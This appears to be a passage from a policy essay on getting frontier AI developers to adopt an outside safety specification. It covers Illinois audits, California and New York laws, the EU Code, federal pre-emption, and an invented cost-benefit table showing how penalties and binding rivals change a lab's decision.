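Mandatory audits give developers a less direct reason to accept an outside specification. An Illinois auditor has to sign the report and certify its results, so a cautious auditor will want a recognised text to cite if someone later challenges the audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 leaves time to build auditing expertise. Evaluators could use the same time to agree on a written definition of "best practices", and the phrase would then bring their definition into the audit.

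Customers can ask developers to conform to a specification before buying from them. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* already advises employers to ask AI suppliers whether they comply with frameworks like those in SB 53. Once a specification exists, a buyer could easily ask about that instead.

Governments have more power here because they buy on a large scale and can set one rule for all their departments. US federal agencies, for example, generally require cloud services to pass a common security review called FedRAMP. But purchasing requirements cover only what the customer buys, so a developer could supply a conforming model to the government while using a more dangerous one inside its own laboratory.

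Insurers can make conformity with the specification a condition of cover, and lenders and investors can require it in their contracts. A developer that sells shares to the public has another reason to be careful, because investors can sue over misleading statements about a material risk. These groups mainly want to avoid their own losses, so they may push harder for cybersecurity than for protection against a pandemic.

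### An adoption decision in numbers

This invented example shows how these levers could change a lab's decision. Each year, conforming to the specification costs the lab $40 million in staff, tests and audits, and the delay costs it $60 million in business lost to faster rivals. In return, it expects to save $20 million a year through lower liability and gain $30 million a year through easier sales and cheaper insurance.

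| | Acting alone | With a penalty for not conforming | With all rivals bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of conforming | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cost of delay | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| **Total cost** | **100** | **100** | **45** |
| Lower liability | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Easier sales and insurance | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected penalty avoided | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| **Total benefit** | **50** | **125** | **50** |
| Decision | Declines | Accepts | Accepts |

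Acting alone, the lab would lose 100 and gain 50 by accepting the specification, so it declines. It accepts if the expected penalty for refusing is above 50, for example 75. It also accepts if the specification binds every rival, because it would then lose only 5 from delay.

An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, the state would need to prove 75 violations a year to reach $75 million. The EU could reach that amount much more easily, because a developer with a turnover of $20 billion faces a maximum fine of $600 million. A one-in-eight chance of paying that fine in a given year is an expected penalty of $75 million. This figure overstates the pressure from the Code itself, because a developer can reject the Code and still comply with the Act. The Commission may also fine far less than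 the maximum.

A rule that binds all rivals is less secure than the table suggests. The comparison of 50 with 45 shows only that the lab would be better off if everyone conformed than if nobody did. If the lab could break the rule while its rivals kept to it, it would save the 40 and gain a lead over them that might be worth 60. Conforming would then again cost it about 100 for a benefit of 50. The lab could therefore sincerely support a common rule and still be tempted to break it, so the rule would need a penalty too.

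The margin of 5 is also small. Part of the 30 from sales and insurance may come from customers who prefer a conforming lab to its rivals, and the lab would lose that part once every lab conforms. If it lost more than 5, it would go back to opposing the rule.

Commercial pressure alone would have to be very strong for the lab to conform voluntarily. With the other figures unchanged, easier sales and insurance would need to be worth more than 80. A law that binds every major developer would do more, because it could both impose a penalty and reduce the cost of delay. These figures exclude any harm that a model might do to the public, most of which the lab would not have to pay for.

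### Obstacles

#### Conflicting jurisdictions

California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A developer can satisfy all three states by always meeting the shortest deadline. It is harder to satisfy regulators who want different tests or worry about different dangers. For example, signatories of the EU Code must assess harmful manipulation, which the three state laws do not list as a catastrophic risk.

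Regulators could reduce the cost by accepting each other's audits. Illinois's rule for this covers only federal texts, so a developer that passed an audit against the EU Code or a future California standard would still need a separate one for Illinois. It could probably hire the same auditor and reuse much of the evidence.

#### Federal pre-emption

Congress can pass a law that overrides the states' rules. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the three state laws stand unless Congress overrides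 them or a court blocks them.

Uncertainty about pre-emption is enough to weaken the incentive that state penalties create. If the lab in the example thinks there is an even chance that pre-emption will remove the penalty of 75, the expected penalty falls to 37.5. The total benefit of conforming is then 87.5, below the cost of 100, so the lab declines.

A federal law could also be the best way to make developers accept an outside specification, because it would bind all American developers at once. Newsom has offered California's November report as a template for one. But a federal law that replaced the state rules with voluntary standards would leave the companies writing their own specifications and remove the penalties for breaking their promises.

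#### Trade secrets and legal risk

Illinois gives auditors access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, but developers can make them read it on the premises and restrict note-taking. Developers can also redact trade secrets from the published report, as long as they describe the redaction and justify it where they safely can. These rules protect secrets fairly well, but state officials also get only a redacted copy, so they may be unable to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a failure.

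Developers may worry more about what an audit finds than about leaks. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications out of court. A company that takes this advice too far might put less in writing, leaving the auditor less to examine.

Australia's government has accepted a recommendation to explore one remedy, which is to limit how regulators can use what a company discloses about incidents and vulnerabilities. Such limits encourage openness, but they have to be narrow, because if a developer could avoid every penalty by reporting a breach, the expected penalty in the example would fall towards zero.

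#### A floor that becomes a ceiling

Once a specification exists, developers may do only what it requires. Customers who ask only whether a model conforms will not reward one that is safer than the specification demands. If conforming gave developers a complete defence against liability, extra precautions would bring no extra legal protection.

The state laws also give developers a reason to promise less, because they penalise companies that break their own frameworks. A developer that promises a limit of 2 per cent and achieves 3 per cent could face a penalty, while a rival that promised 5 per cent and achieved 4 per cent would not, although its model is more dangerous.

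Legislators could reserve penalties for breaches of the common minimum and for false statements. A company that missed a stricter voluntary target would only have to disclose the failure. The specification could also have several levels, so that buyers and insurers could reward a developer for exceeding the minimum. Either change would help only briefly unless the drafters raised the minimum as methods improved.

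### Should companies keep writing the rules?

A good practical argument for leaving company rules in place and enforcing them is that insisting on an outside specification may result in no law at all. CSIS finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that followed industry practice became law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then signed the much lighter SB 53 a year later.

Company frameworks already exist, and regulators can enforce them now, whereas an outside specification still lacks well-supported thresholds. A developer also has less excuse for breaking rules it wrote itself. Public frameworks let legislators compare several approaches before choosing one.

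The reply is that enforcement makes a developer more likely to keep its promise but doesn't make the promise adequate, and a developer can avoid a fine by weakening its framework. Enforcement also doesn't relieve the pressure from rivals. In the example, the lab declines to delay because its competitors will not wait, and it would have the same reason to leave such a delay out of its own framework. Only a rule that also binds its competitors removes that reason.

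The practical argument is still a good guide to the order in which to take these steps. A legislature that cannot agree on a pass mark could keep the company frameworks, require a trial period of common tests, and give a public agency the power to set a minimum standard later. The legislature would need to grant that power at the start, because developers used to setting their own thresholds would have good reason to oppose it afterwards.
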